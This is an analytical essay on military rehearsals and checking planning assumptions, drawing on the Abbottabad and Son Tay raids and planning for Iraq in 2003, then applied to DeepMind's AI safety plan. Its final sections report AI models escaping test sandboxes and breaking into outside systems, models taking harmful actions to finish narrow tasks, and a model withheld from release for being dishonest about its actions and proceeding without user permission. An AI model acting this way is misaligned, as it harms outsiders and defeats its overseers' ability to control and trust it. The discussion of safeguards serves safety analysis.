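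On the night of the raid, 2 May in Pakistan, the first helicopter began to sink as it hovered, and the pilot brought it down hard in the yard. Nicholas Schmidle reported an explanation in the *New Yorker* that August. A hovering helicopter stays up by pushing air down, and it loses lift if it sinks into that moving air. The high solid walls had kept the air from escaping, and the warm night had made matters worse. The replica in North Carolina had chain-link fencing instead of walls, so the air had flowed out and the problem never appeared in rehearsal.

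Schmidle had not interviewed the SEALs who carried out the raid, and much of the official record is secret. His explanation is physically plausible, but it is hard to know how much of the trouble came from the walls and how much from the heat.

The second pilot saw the crash and landed outside the compound, so both groups went in from the ground. Schmidle also reports that Admiral William McRaven, who commanded the operation, told the CIA director that his men were prepared for this and would deal with it. The men killed bin Laden, blew up the damaged helicopter and left on a reserve aircraft, with no Americans killed.

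As at Son Tay, the force adapted well to the loss of a helicopter. The replica's fence is a more interesting failure than the empty cells because the planners had the information they needed. They had studied pictures of the compound for months and knew that it had solid walls. Whoever built the replica presumably chose a fence because it would stop people well enough, but a solid wall also blocks air, which mattered to the pilot.

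In both cases, the rehearsal could reveal mismatches among the people, movements and timings it represented, but it could not test an assumption that the planners had built into the model. The replica used a fence in place of a wall, and everyone who practised there accepted the assumption that a fence was good enough. The failed hostage rescue in Iran had the same limit, since a full rehearsal in an American desert would have tested the plan only in American weather.

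A staff can deal with part of this problem by listing, before the rehearsal, how the model differs from the real place and asking each participant which differences could affect his or her part. On a list for the Abbottabad replica, "fence instead of wall" would have meant nothing to most of the SEALs, but a pilot might have seen that it mattered. A list would not have helped at Son Tay, because the model assumed there were prisoners in the camp and nobody knew that there were none.

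Bin Laden's presence was a premise of the same kind, and it was also uncertain. Mark Bowden, in *The Finish* (2012), reports that the estimates officials gave President Obama ranged from about 30% to 95%. The chance of finding and killing bin Laden was

P(he is there) × P(the raid works, given that he is there).

In an invented example, bin Laden has a 50% chance of being in the compound, and rehearsals raise the raid's chance of success if he is there from 70% to 90%. The overall chance of success then rises from 35% to 45%. More rehearsal could never raise it above 50%, but a clear photograph of bin Laden in the garden could nearly double it. The raiders at Son Tay had an excellent chance of rescuing any prisoners in the camp, but they did not know that the camp held none.

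### McRaven's case for repetition

McRaven had long been thinking about rehearsals. In a 1993 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, published in 1995 as *Spec Ops*, he tried to explain how small forces defeat larger ones in strong positions. He studied eight raids: six from the Second World War, Son Tay, and the Israeli rescue of hostages at Entebbe in 1976.

McRaven's explanation depends on what he calls relative superiority, the point at which a small attacking force gains a decisive advantage over its enemy. The force is very vulnerable until then, and the longer it takes, the more chances the enemy has to react and the more things go wrong by accident. He derives six principles for reaching relative superiority quickly and keeping it: simplicity, security, repetition, surprise, speed and purpose.

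Soldiers who have done a task many times do it faster, which shortens the time they are vulnerable. Full-dress rehearsals also reveal weaknesses in a plan that looked sound on paper. The Son Tay raid supports both claims, since the men were fast and had learned while rehearsing in Florida what they could not hit in the dark.

McRaven's choice of cases weakens his argument. Most of the eight raids succeeded, and he counts Son Tay as a well-executed raid that failed because of poor intelligence. Finding that successful raiders had rehearsed doesn't show that rehearsal made them successful, because unsuccessful raiders may have rehearsed just as much. Suppose that 80 of 100 raiding teams rehearse thoroughly, 20 do not, and half of each group succeeds. Rehearsal then makes no difference, yet anyone who studied only the 50 successful teams would find that 40 had rehearsed thoroughly.

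An operation can fail even after thorough rehearsal and a good last rehearsal. Before the raid on Dieppe in August 1942, the attackers held two large rehearsals on the English coast. The first went badly and the second much better. At Dieppe the Germans killed, wounded or captured well over half of the roughly 5,000 Canadians who took part. The raid was, however, far larger than the operations McRaven's theory is meant for.

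His raids also had other advantages. Forces that can rehearse one assault for weeks usually have picked soldiers, the best equipment and the attention of senior leaders, any of which might explain their success. A comparison that included failed raids of the same kind, with similar troops and preparation time, would be much more convincing.

Still, McRaven's account of how repetition works is believable without the statistics, because climbing out of a helicopter at night is riskier beside someone who has never done it before. Repetition is harder for an ordinary brigade, which may have only hours between receiving an order and attacking, and a different task the next day.

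### Whether rehearsal makes a bad plan feel sound

Repeatedly rehearsing a plan may help people carry it out, but it may also make them more certain that the plan is right. Experiments on explanation and imagination give some reason to expect this added certainty.

In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and his colleagues had students read the history of a real psychiatric patient and explain why he might later have done some particular thing, such as killing himself or joining the Peace Corps. Although the students knew the event was hypothetical, they afterwards considered it more likely than students who had not explained it did. John Carroll found something similar before the 1976 American presidential election. People who imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning thought that candidate's victory more likely.

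Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He concluded that people become more confident in a possibility after any task that has them temporarily treat it as true. When they explain or imagine it, they view the problem as if it were true, interpret the evidence to fit, and look for more evidence that supports it. They often continue to do this, at least in part, after the task ends.

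A rehearsal has much the same structure. For two hours, the leaders of the brigade on Route South Dakota act on the plan's assumption that the bridge will hold, and they watch the convoy's marker cross it. Watching the marker cross, even in three drills, is not evidence about the bridge, but it may feel like evidence.

These experiments measured a different belief from the research on the illusion of explanatory depth, which seems to conflict with them. In that research, people who tried to explain how a thing works became less sure that they understood it. A battalion commander at the model may discover that she doesn't know how the engineers will reach the roadblock, yet become more confident that the operation will succeed. She is right to be less sure of her understanding, but whether she should be more confident of success depends on which problems in the plan the group has fixed.

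A rehearsal that goes badly may have the opposite effect. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and his colleagues, students who imagined catching a disease with vague, hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. Leaders who struggle to picture the attack because the timings keep failing may also lose confidence. This suggests that a smooth final run is more worrying than a bad one, particularly if the simulated enemy was defeated on schedule.

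Nobody seems to have measured officers' confidence in a plan's premises before and after a rehearsal, so all of this is extrapolated from experiments, mostly on students who spent a few minutes on an event that didn't concern them. Officers who are about to risk their lives have much better reason to keep questioning a premise, such as whether a bridge will hold. But they also spend far longer working on the plan, and their colleagues all treat it as true.

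A rehearsal can probably make a bad plan feel sound when the fault lies in something the rehearsal never varies. Some of the extra confidence is deserved. The soldiers who trained for Son Tay had good reason to believe they could take the prison, and hesitation might have killed them. But they had no better reason in November than in September to believe it held prisoners.

Experiments also suggest a partial remedy. People who have to explain the opposite outcome, or another plausible one, usually become less attached to the first. A commander can get some of this benefit by rehearsing a branch in which a key assumption has failed, such as one where the bridge is closed, so that the leaders have to work through the consequences.

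The staff can also check whether the drill has affected its judgement. Before and after the drill, each leader privately writes down the probability that the units can carry out the plan together and the probability that the bridge will support the lorries. The first probability should change, because the leaders have just watched the units try. If the second has risen, the commander should ask why, because nobody measured the bridge during the drill.

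## How findings get lost: the planning for Iraq in 2002 and 2003

A staff can learn that its plan rests on a doubtful premise and still carry out the plan unchanged. American officials did this before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Seven months earlier, military planners had written down their key assumptions, several of which turned out to be badly wrong. A month before the invasion, hundreds of officials met for a rehearsal and found serious gaps in the plans for running the country afterwards. Most of those gaps remained when Baghdad fell.

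### What the planners assumed in August 2002

US Central Command, under General Tommy Franks, drew up the invasion plan and presented it to President George W. Bush on PowerPoint slides. *Top Secret Polo Step* (Battle and Blanton, 2007) published a set of these slides, which the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, had obtained through a freedom of information request.

One slide, dated 15 August 2002, is headed "Key Planning Assumptions". The planners assumed that the State Department would promote a "broad-based, credible provisional government" before the invasion, and that Iraqi troops would stay in their garrisons and not fight the Americans. They also assumed that Iraq could use weapons of mass destruction, a belief also found in the intelligence estimate of that October. In a briefing ten days before the date on the slide, they projected that only 5,000 American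 troops would remain in Iraq by December 2006.

The actual number of troops that month was about 140,000, 28 times as many, according to Salon's *The Pentagon plan for Iraq*. In January 2007 Bush said he needed to send 21,500 more.

The projection depended heavily on the assumptions about the government and the army. The Americans would have to run the country themselves if it had no government, and guard it themselves if the Iraqi army went home. Either job would take far more than 5,000 troops. The planners had written both assumptions down, which many staffs don't do.

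The assumption about a provisional government was hard to test as worded. The State Department could promote one for months without producing it, and the statement on the slide would still be true. A more useful version would have been "By the day of the invasion, Iraqi leaders will have formed a government that can run the ministries", with a date by which Central Command needed to know whether this would happen.

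Few people were in a position to object. The planners said their work was limited to "a very small group" thinking "outside the box" but "inside a compartment", meaning that only people on an approved list could see it. The planners of the Iranian hostage rescue had also kept critics out to preserve secrecy. Yet Central Command already had a very different estimate. Its 1998 plan called for more than 380,000 troops, and a 1999 war game held by Franks's predecessor, Anthony Zinni, assumed 400,000 and still ended in disorder.

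Thomas Blanton, who runs the National Security Archive, calls the assumptions "delusions". In *After Saddam* (2008), a history RAND prepared for the Army, Nora Bensahel, Olga Oliker and their colleagues think the administration's hopes for postwar Iraq were no less reasonable than many gloomier predictions. They think the problem was that nobody seriously challenged those hopes.

Intelligence analysis supported some of the hopes. The notes to "Final Preparations for War and its Aftermath", a chapter of *War and Decision* by the senior Pentagon official Douglas Feith, quote a January 2003 assessment that described the local police and regular army as less tainted by Saddam Hussein's rule than other agencies and able to help with law enforcement. This was a reason to think that Iraqis might accept the police, but it was not evidence that the police would turn up for work.

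### What the rock drill exposed

In January 2003 Bush put the Defense Department in charge of postwar Iraq. The department set up the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance (ORHA) under Jay Garner, a retired Army lieutenant general. On 21 and 22 February, Garner gathered several hundred people at the National Defense University in Washington for a rock drill, so called, he later explained, because "you turn over all the rocks" to find problems. The military and civilian agencies that would run postwar Iraq had never all met in one place before.

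The event consisted mostly of briefings by ORHA's officials and had little in common with a drill in which leaders move markers across a terrain model. One participant described it to RAND's researchers as a "bunch of guys sitting around a table". *The Department of Defense Takes Charge*, a chapter of *Hard Lessons* (2009), the American government's history of the reconstruction, lists the briefings' six topics: planning assumptions, requirements, high-impact actions, measures of success, policy decisions needed, and "showstoppers". The officials spent much of the time on teams of advisers for 23 Iraqi ministries.

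Albert Whitley, a British major general planning the postwar phase at the ground forces' headquarters, was harsher. He told the Iraq Inquiry (2016), Britain's official investigation of the war, that a rock drill "assumes there is a plan – there was not". Officials instead described how they would rewrite children's history books or create an Iraqi mortgage agency. Whitley wrote this in 2011, long after the occupation had gone badly, but the British embassy had reported two days after the drill that planning was at "a very rudimentary stage".

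A drill can show whether the units' actions fit together only if there is a plan. Even without one, it can reveal that nobody has planned a particular action, and Garner's drill did this well.

The most serious gap was policing. According to the official notes, the planned forces were too small to secure the main cities, "let alone for providing an interim police function". Central Command's representatives said the military would remove Saddam and defeat his forces but would not provide security afterwards, and nobody could say who would. George Ward, who was in charge of humanitarian relief, asked how he should protect his convoys. A senior officer from Central Command told him to "hire war lords". Ward knew that Iraq, unlike Afghanistan, had no warlords. Dick Mayer, a former police officer at the Justice Department, proposed rushing in 5,000 international police advisers, but nobody made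 plans to send them.

The drill also showed that ORHA had almost no money. In ORHA's *Inter-Agency Rehearsal and Planning Conference* (2003), the slides for the drill, the civil administration team estimated what it would need for the first six months:

| Purpose | Estimated need |
|---|---|
| Oil industry | $300 million to $1 billion |
| Iraqi news media | $55 million |
| Law, justice and border security | $40 million |
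| All other government functions | $27 million |
| Available or promised | $0 |

The salaries of Iraqi civil servants would be extra. The team had ten people, including its coordinator and deputy, but aimed to have every ministry working under Iraqi control, or ready for handover, within 360 days.

Nobody at the drill knew what kind of government would take over. The notes include the questions of what sort of future government the Americans had in mind and "how do we plan to get there?" Six months earlier, Central Command had assumed that a provisional government would be ready before the invasion. Bush had since decided against forming one that early, and his envoy told Iraqi opposition leaders so in late February.

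The British delegation had hoped to learn how the Americans would divide the country into sectors and which one Britain might have to run. A British Treasury official had just warned that a sector could cost hundreds of millions of pounds a year and commit Britain for up to five years. The drill did not settle how the country would be divided. Dominick Chilcott, who led the delegation, reported afterwards that the American military wanted seven sectors and ORHA wanted three.

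The British had a reason to emphasize the gaps, because they had come to persuade the Americans that the job was too big for one country and needed the authority of the United Nations. The American note-takers and ORHA had no such motive, but their notes and slides describe much the same problems with policing, money and government.

The advisory teams depended on Iraq's ministries continuing to work after the Americans replaced their top officials, but the drill did less to test this assumption. RAND found that the ministries could not run the country once the leading members of Saddam's party had gone. As with the replica of the house in Abbottabad, the organizers had built a false premise into the rehearsal, and choosing better advisers could not reveal it.

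### Why so little changed

ORHA's staff raised the open issues many times over the following months, including in video conferences with Franks and Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense. They also prepared a "cop on the beat" briefing, which argued that coalition troops had to be ready to provide security if the Iraqi police could not. The briefing reached at least the committee of deputy department heads. RAND reports that the staff were always told the military would not do this, but not who would.

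Part of the trouble was that the people who relied on an assumption were not responsible for making it true. Central Command's planners had left the provisional government to the State Department. By February 2003 the State Department no longer led postwar planning and the president had rejected a provisional government, but American force levels still depended on a quick handover to Iraqis.

The war plan formally made the ground forces' command responsible for operations after the fighting, including security. Franks, however, thought that officials in Washington should handle the aftermath, and he recalls in his memoirs telling them to deal with "the day after" while he dealt with the war. Civilians at the drill expected the military to keep order, so each side could reasonably believe that the other was responsible.

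The drill also came too late. It ended 26 days before the invasion, and ORHA was only a month old. Garner and his staff left for Kuwait on 16 March. The National Security Council, which coordinates the departments for the president, did not issue strategic guidance for the postwar period until late March, after the war had begun. On 27 and 28 March, Garner got the four groups of postwar planners into one room. By then, they could only stop their separate plans from interfering with each other.

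Garner had no authority over the military plan and did not know what was in it until shortly before the war. ORHA had prepared to start work in Basra, in the south, as soon as troops secured the city. In the second week of March, Garner learned that most of the troops would go straight to Baghdad, which made many of ORHA's plans useless. Some officers at his drill had orders limiting their cooperation, and senior State Department officials had stayed away.

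During the drill, Garner noticed a man asking sharp questions and learned that he was Thomas Warrick, who had led a year-long State Department study of postwar Iraq. Nobody had told Garner about the study. He hired Warrick immediately, but Rumsfeld soon ordered Garner to remove him.

Garner may also have been slow to press his case. Tim Cross, a British general working with ORHA, reported on 25 February that Garner was irritated by how little his American colleagues understood the task, but that Garner did not seem to have raised this with Rumsfeld. When Garner told Rumsfeld that rebuilding Iraq would cost billions, Rumsfeld replied that he was "sadly mistaken" if he expected to spend even one billion dollars of American money. Over the next five years the United States appropriated nearly $50 billion for rebuilding.

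On 10 March Garner finally briefed the president, who could have delayed the war. Garner asked for money to pay Iraqi public servants, police and soldiers, for international forces to come in quickly after Saddam fell, and for permission to use the Iraqi army for reconstruction. The meeting took less than an hour. Bush approved the use of the army, which everyone in the room thought was an excellent idea. But the plan relied on there still being Iraqi units to use, much the same assumption that Central Command had made in August, and most of the soldiers went home during the fighting.

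The British government also had some power to act on the drill's findings, because it could have withheld its troops. Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, had told Prime Minister Tony Blair in January that Britain needed a satisfactory postwar plan before it decided to deploy them. After the drill, British officials pressed the Americans harder in meetings, but Chilcott told the Iraq Inquiry that he could not remember anyone giving the poor American preparation as a reason to stay out. Hoon had also taken a list of concerns to the Pentagon in February. He told the inquiry that the Americans had welcomed the list, but he accepted that they had not followed up every item.

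Perhaps no procedure would have made much difference. RAND suggests that once the leaders had decided on war, they may have seen doubts about the aftermath as bureaucratic obstruction. Proper policing of Baghdad might not have prevented the insurgency, either. But the notes from February had warned of exactly the kind of disorder that came in April, when looters stripped the city and American troops had no orders to stop them and perhaps too few people to do it.

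### The planners' defence

Some of Central Command's assumptions failed because politicians later changed their minds. Salon notes, in fairness to Franks and his staff, that they had expected the State Department to promote a provisional government and could not have known in August 2002 that the administration would drop the idea. It adds that the administration ignored much of the State Department's postwar planning.

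This is a good defence of the planners' judgement in August but a weaker one of the final plan, because Bush ruled out an early provisional government before the invasion, when there was still time to check what else had depended on it. Instead, officials kept expecting to cut the American force to between 30,000 and 40,000 troops by the autumn of 2003.

The defence is also weaker in the case of the Iraqi army. The assumption that the troops would stay in their garrisons had already proved wrong by the time the American occupation authority formally dissolved the army in May 2003, a decision many people have blamed for later violence.

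Tony Snow, the White House press secretary, offered a broader excuse when a reporter asked him about the slides in 2007. "I'm not sure anything went wrong," he said, according to Salon's *Snow on Iraq war planning* (2007). He called the slides a 2002 assessment and recalled that people had once expected the American Civil War to end at Manassas, its first major battle. He was right that nobody should expect a four-year forecast of a war to be accurate, but that makes it more important to revise the forecast when its assumptions fail. The troop cuts planned for autumn 2003 suggest that officials had kept most of their optimism.

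### Making sure that someone acts

A staff can avoid some of these failures by giving every serious finding an owner, a deadline, a decision-maker who can delay the operation, and a recheck date. These rules are inferences from this case and the practices described earlier, and nobody has tested them as a set.

**The owner of a problem needs the means to fix it and has to accept the job aloud.** ORHA's slides proposed that its director, Garner, deal with the missing money by going "to appeal to State and NSC". He controlled neither, so he could only ask. The Pentagon's budget chief would have been a better owner. If two organizations each say a problem belongs to the other, as happened with policing, the finding should go the same day to someone who can give orders to both.

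**The deadline depends on how long the remedy takes.** The latest useful date for a decision is

start of the operation − time needed to carry out the remedy.

If it took eight weeks to recruit 5,000 police advisers and get them to Iraq, someone would have had to approve them by 23 January, a month before the drill, for them to arrive by the invasion on 20 March. When the drill ended, any remedy that took longer than 26 days meant postponing the invasion or starting without that remedy. A staff should therefore hold its drill early enough to carry out the slowest remedy it is likely to need.

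**The decision-maker must be able to delay the operation.** ORHA called its worst problems showstoppers, but nobody at the drill had the authority to stop the invasion. The decision-maker can provide the remedy, delay the operation, or accept the risk and sign a short statement of why. Bush might well have accepted the risk, since hundreds of thousands of troops can't wait in the desert indefinitely. Even so, with a signed statement that there would be no police in Baghdad, the ground commanders would have known to prepare their soldiers for looters.

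Only findings that could defeat the purpose of the operation should go to the president. A president doesn't need to decide whether Iraq should have three sectors or seven. Rumsfeld could have settled that quickly, because both Central Command and ORHA answered to him.

**At the recheck, the staff asks whether the remedy is in place and what it now depends on.** The second question matters because a remedy can introduce new assumptions or repeat old ones. On 12 March, Feith presented a replacement for the provisional government, an Iraqi Interim Authority that would share power with the Americans soon after Saddam fell. Bush endorsed the plan, which assumed that Iraq's government institutions would survive the war reasonably intact.

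The log below shows what Garner's recorder could have written at the end of the drill. The findings are real, but the owners, dates and choices are invented.

| Finding, 22 February 2003 | Owner | Due | Decision-maker and choices | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has agreed to police the cities, and the planned force is too small to secure them | Commander of the ground forces | 1 March: number of troops and police needed in Baghdad, and the earliest date they can be there | The president: send them, delay the invasion, or accept the risk in writing | 8 March, and two days before the invasion: which units have the job, and do they have orders for dealing with looters? |
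| Civil administration has none of the $425 million to $1.1 billion it needs for six months; Iraqi salaries are extra | Pentagon budget chief | 3 March: money released, or a written refusal | The president, advised by the secretary of defense: fund the plan, delay, or cut the plan to fit the money | 10 March: can ORHA sign contracts and pay salaries in the first week? |
| There will be no provisional government by the day of the invasion, although the military plan assumed one | Under secretary of defense for policy | 3 March: a replacement, and a list of everything in the military plan that relied on the old assumption | The president: approve the replacement, delay, or prepare for direct American rule | The day Baghdad falls: are the ministries and police at work? If not, begin the branch plan for direct rule |

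The third entry would probably have helped Central Command most, because its owner has to trace what else the failed assumption affects. The expected number of troops would have been near the top of that list.

Even after an issue has been raised with the secretary of defense, its entry stays open until the owner can show that the remedy is in place or that the decision-maker has signed to accept the risk.

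## Checking the assumptions of an AI safety plan

Central Command's planners wrote down their assumptions about Iraq, and officials kept acting as if those assumptions were true after they had proved wrong. Companies that build advanced AI also base their plans on guesses about the future, and at least one has stated its guesses clearly enough for outsiders to check them.

### What developers already do

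*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). One chapter gives the evidence for each of five "core assumptions" and explains how the assumption affects the plan. The paper also recommends stress tests, in which a red team tries to show that an assumption in the plan is false. For tests of misuse, it recommends a red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

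Developers have also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the method comes from older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it as a way for developers of the most capable ("frontier") systems to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

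The simplest safety case is that a system can't do the harm in question. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, because it failed a set of hacking tests. Safety engineers call a reason why such an argument could fail a defeater. In 2015 John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute sorted defeaters by the part of the argument they attack:

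| Part attacked | Defeater in the hacking example |
|---|---|
| The claim | An amateur has already used the model for such an attack |
| The evidence | Several tests were broken, so no model could have passed them |
| The step from evidence to claim | The tests gave the model ten minutes, and an attacker has weeks |

A list of defeaters is close to a list of key assumptions with each one negated. For example, the assumption "ten minutes is long enough to reveal the skill" becomes the defeater "ten minutes is too short." People who can't identify their own assumptions may find it easier to think of ways they could be wrong.

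Outsiders sometimes review these arguments. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that one of its models would sabotage people's work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it and agreed that the risk was very low, but questioned some of the reasoning and evidence. A good murder board might likewise accept a conclusion while finding weak points in the case for it.

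These practices come mostly from engineering and computer security. Using the intelligence analysts' four-step check on DeepMind's plan is a proposal, and the signposts suggested below are not DeepMind's.

### The five assumptions in DeepMind's plan

The first step is to write down the plan's judgement, which is roughly that a developer can avoid severe harm by training models to pursue the intended goals and by limiting the damage if that training fails. Training requires good oversight of the model's work, with AI systems helping people find faults in it. To limit the damage, the developer restricts the model's access and monitors what it does, as if it were an employee who may be disloyal. Shah and colleagues call this a research agenda with many open problems. It concerns systems that would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

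The plan first assumes that the current paradigm will continue, meaning that developers will keep improving AI by combining more computing power and data with learning, search and better algorithms. In support, it notes that the computing power used for training has grown about fourfold a year for 14 years, that companies have invested heavily in this approach, and that no mature rival exists.

This assumption has held so far. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still building their strongest models with large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. But a feature that safety work relies on could disappear even if the paradigm continues. DeepMind hopes to make oversight easier by having models explain their reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the company's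 flagship model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

If progress under the current paradigm stalls, the failure of DeepMind's plan does little harm, because the danger stops growing too. If another paradigm replaces it, Shah and colleagues accept that many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate". The numbered list of assumptions in the paper's summary includes only the other four, and the current paradigm appears only as a qualification to one of them. An executive who read only the summary could easily miss the assumption whose failure would do the most damage.

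Another assumption is that AI will keep improving after it matches the best humans. The clearest precedent is chess, where the top program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882. With a gap that large, the program should take nearly 99% of the points. Shah and colleagues also looked for a principled reason why progress should stop at the human level and did not find one.

It follows that people will eventually need AI to help them check AI. They already need it for a different reason, the volume of material to check, although AI is not yet good enough at the work. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three outside researchers who investigated had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to other AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent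 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their report as saying that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

DeepMind is also uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but thinks 2030 is plausible. The forecasts it reviews vary widely and keep changing. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. The date was 2060 when researchers were surveyed in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

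An assumption that the date is uncertain is almost impossible to refute, as was Central Command's assumption that the State Department would "promote" a provisional government. A more useful version would be "Our safeguards will be ready before the first system that needs them." DeepMind wants mitigations that developers can deploy quickly at any time. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that this is hard. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened its defences. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of other workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to safer environments.

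The fourth assumption is that AI progress may accelerate, because AI systems that automate research could help build better AI systems, which would then do research even faster. Shah and colleagues find this plausible based on economic growth models. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that "fully autonomous" self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

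However, a milder version of the problem has appeared. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, by that spring, the company was producing practice environments for its models faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Anthropic does not blame AI-driven research for the backlog. Still, Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up capability and safety research at similar rates for the foreseeable future, and a growing backlog would be an early sign that they are wrong.

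Finally, DeepMind relies on approximate continuity, meaning that capabilities will not jump unless computing power or research effort does too. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time. If this assumption holds, a developer can learn from each model before building the next and put off some problems, such as those of superintelligence. OpenAI relied on a similar assumption in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and studied smaller ones first.

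The evidence on continuity is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and restored limited access. This is the kind of learning DeepMind hopes for, but the existing tests had missed the failures.

Two months later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI's tests caught this before release. But DeepMind's assumption is about capability, and a new model can be only slightly more capable than the last one yet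 behave worse.

| Assumption | Possible signpost | What falls if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | A system built in a very different way comes close to the best models | Much of the plan, including training methods and monitors designed for today's models |
| No human ceiling | Years of added computing power bring no gains beyond the best humans | Little; people would still need AI's help with the volume of work |
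| Uncertain timelines | A model reaches a danger threshold before its safeguards are ready | The claim that developers can apply the mitigations at any time |
| Acceleration is possible | New models arrive faster while the backlog of safety reviews grows | If progress outruns safety work, the hope of noticing new problems in time; if progress never accelerates, only the reason for haste |
| Approximate continuity | A model far exceeds what its developer predicted from smaller ones | The value of tests on smaller models, and the decision to put off superintelligence |

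Three of the five assumptions mainly describe dangers that DeepMind is preparing for. If AI turns out to have a human ceiling, arrives late, or never accelerates, DeepMind will have been more careful than it needed to be. Multiplying the probabilities of all five would therefore not give the plan's chance of success. The plan depends much more heavily on the other two assumptions, that the current paradigm will continue and that progress will be continuous. These are linked, since a new paradigm is one of the likelier causes of a sudden jump. A team with two hours for the check should probably spend most of it on these two.

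### Premises missing from the list

Some of the plan's assumptions appear outside its chapter on assumptions. For example, the defence against misuse depends on dangerous capabilities appearing first in frontier models from a few central developers. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this may not last. If people could get the same capability by combining several easily copied components, a developer could not block it by guarding one of them.

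Shah and colleagues also set aside the risk of "goal drift", in which a model's goals change as it learns during use, partly because AI systems seemed poor at learning new skills on the spot. The paper cites ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. But in December 2024, about four months before the paper came out, OpenAI's o3 model had scored between 76% and 88% on those puzzles, depending on how much computing power it used. One of the reasons for postponing the problem was therefore already out of date, though the result doesn't show that o3's goals would drift. The paper asks researchers to keep monitoring this ability, which is a sensible signpost, but someone has to be responsible for tracking it.

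Dewar found that the US Army's planners had not written down their assumption that there would still be a separate Army. The matching assumption here is that DeepMind should keep building advanced AI systems. Shah and colleagues note that one careful developer achieves little if a careless one races ahead, but they leave governance outside the paper's scope. DeepMind's staff may find the assumption awkward to discuss, so an outsider on the team could ask what DeepMind would do if its own stress tests kept failing while its competitors carried on.

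### Test environments that were not isolated

Developers test a model for dangerous skills by letting it try to use them, often with its normal safeguards switched off. This is safe only if the model can't reach anything real, so developers run the tests in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to be sealed off. DeepMind's plan includes sandboxing among its defences.

In the summer of 2026 this premise failed repeatedly. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped controlled test environments, and some broke into other organizations' systems, Mediafax reports. California has since sued OpenAI. Its attorney general alleges in the lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

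Anthropic's three cases happened in an environment run by another company. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the way the environment was set up. It had spent the spring strengthening its own systems, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The gap was at the boundary between two organizations, as it was with policing in Baghdad.

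The false assumption was also in the models' instructions, which stated that they had no internet access. Anthropic thinks the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet to fit what they had been told. It does not treat this as a full explanation, because the models were also willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The new wording is still a clear instruction even if somebody has set up the environment wrongly and the models do have access.

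An entry for this premise, written like the one for the bridge, might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Nothing in the test environment can reach a real system |
| Basis | The testing company's description of its setup; nobody has checked it today |
| Rating | Uncertain |
| If false | The model may harm outsiders who have not agreed to take part |
| Signpost | Any unexpected connection, or a model probing the edges of the environment |
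| Shaping action | Try to get out under close supervision, inside a second sandbox, before the evaluation |
| Hedging action | State the limits in the model's instructions and monitor every run |
| Branch plan and trigger | End the run and alert a person at the first unexpected connection |
| Owner | A named engineer at the developer, even when another company runs the test |

Most of these actions come from the rules Anthropic introduced afterwards, so the entry benefits from hindsight. But planners should ask "How do we know it is sealed?" in an ordinary assumptions check. Asking it doesn't require the kind of inside knowledge that analysts needed to suspect the satellite photographs of Iraq.

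The team would also have to ask how often the test runs. Cybersecurity evaluations may run thousands of times. Suppose, with invented figures, that each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of affecting a real system. Over 5,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.9999^5000 ≈ 39%.

In practice the runs are not independent, because many use the same environment. If that environment is open, all of them are exposed.

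### What the two companies changed

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Testers must confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and monitor the model's actions as they happen. They must also check that the task is possible, because an agent with an impossible task will often look for another way to complete it. Inside the company, an automated system now blocks attempts to escape. When Anthropic searched its recent internal records, it found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tools to reach off-limits outside systems, but it did find various setup errors that models had used.

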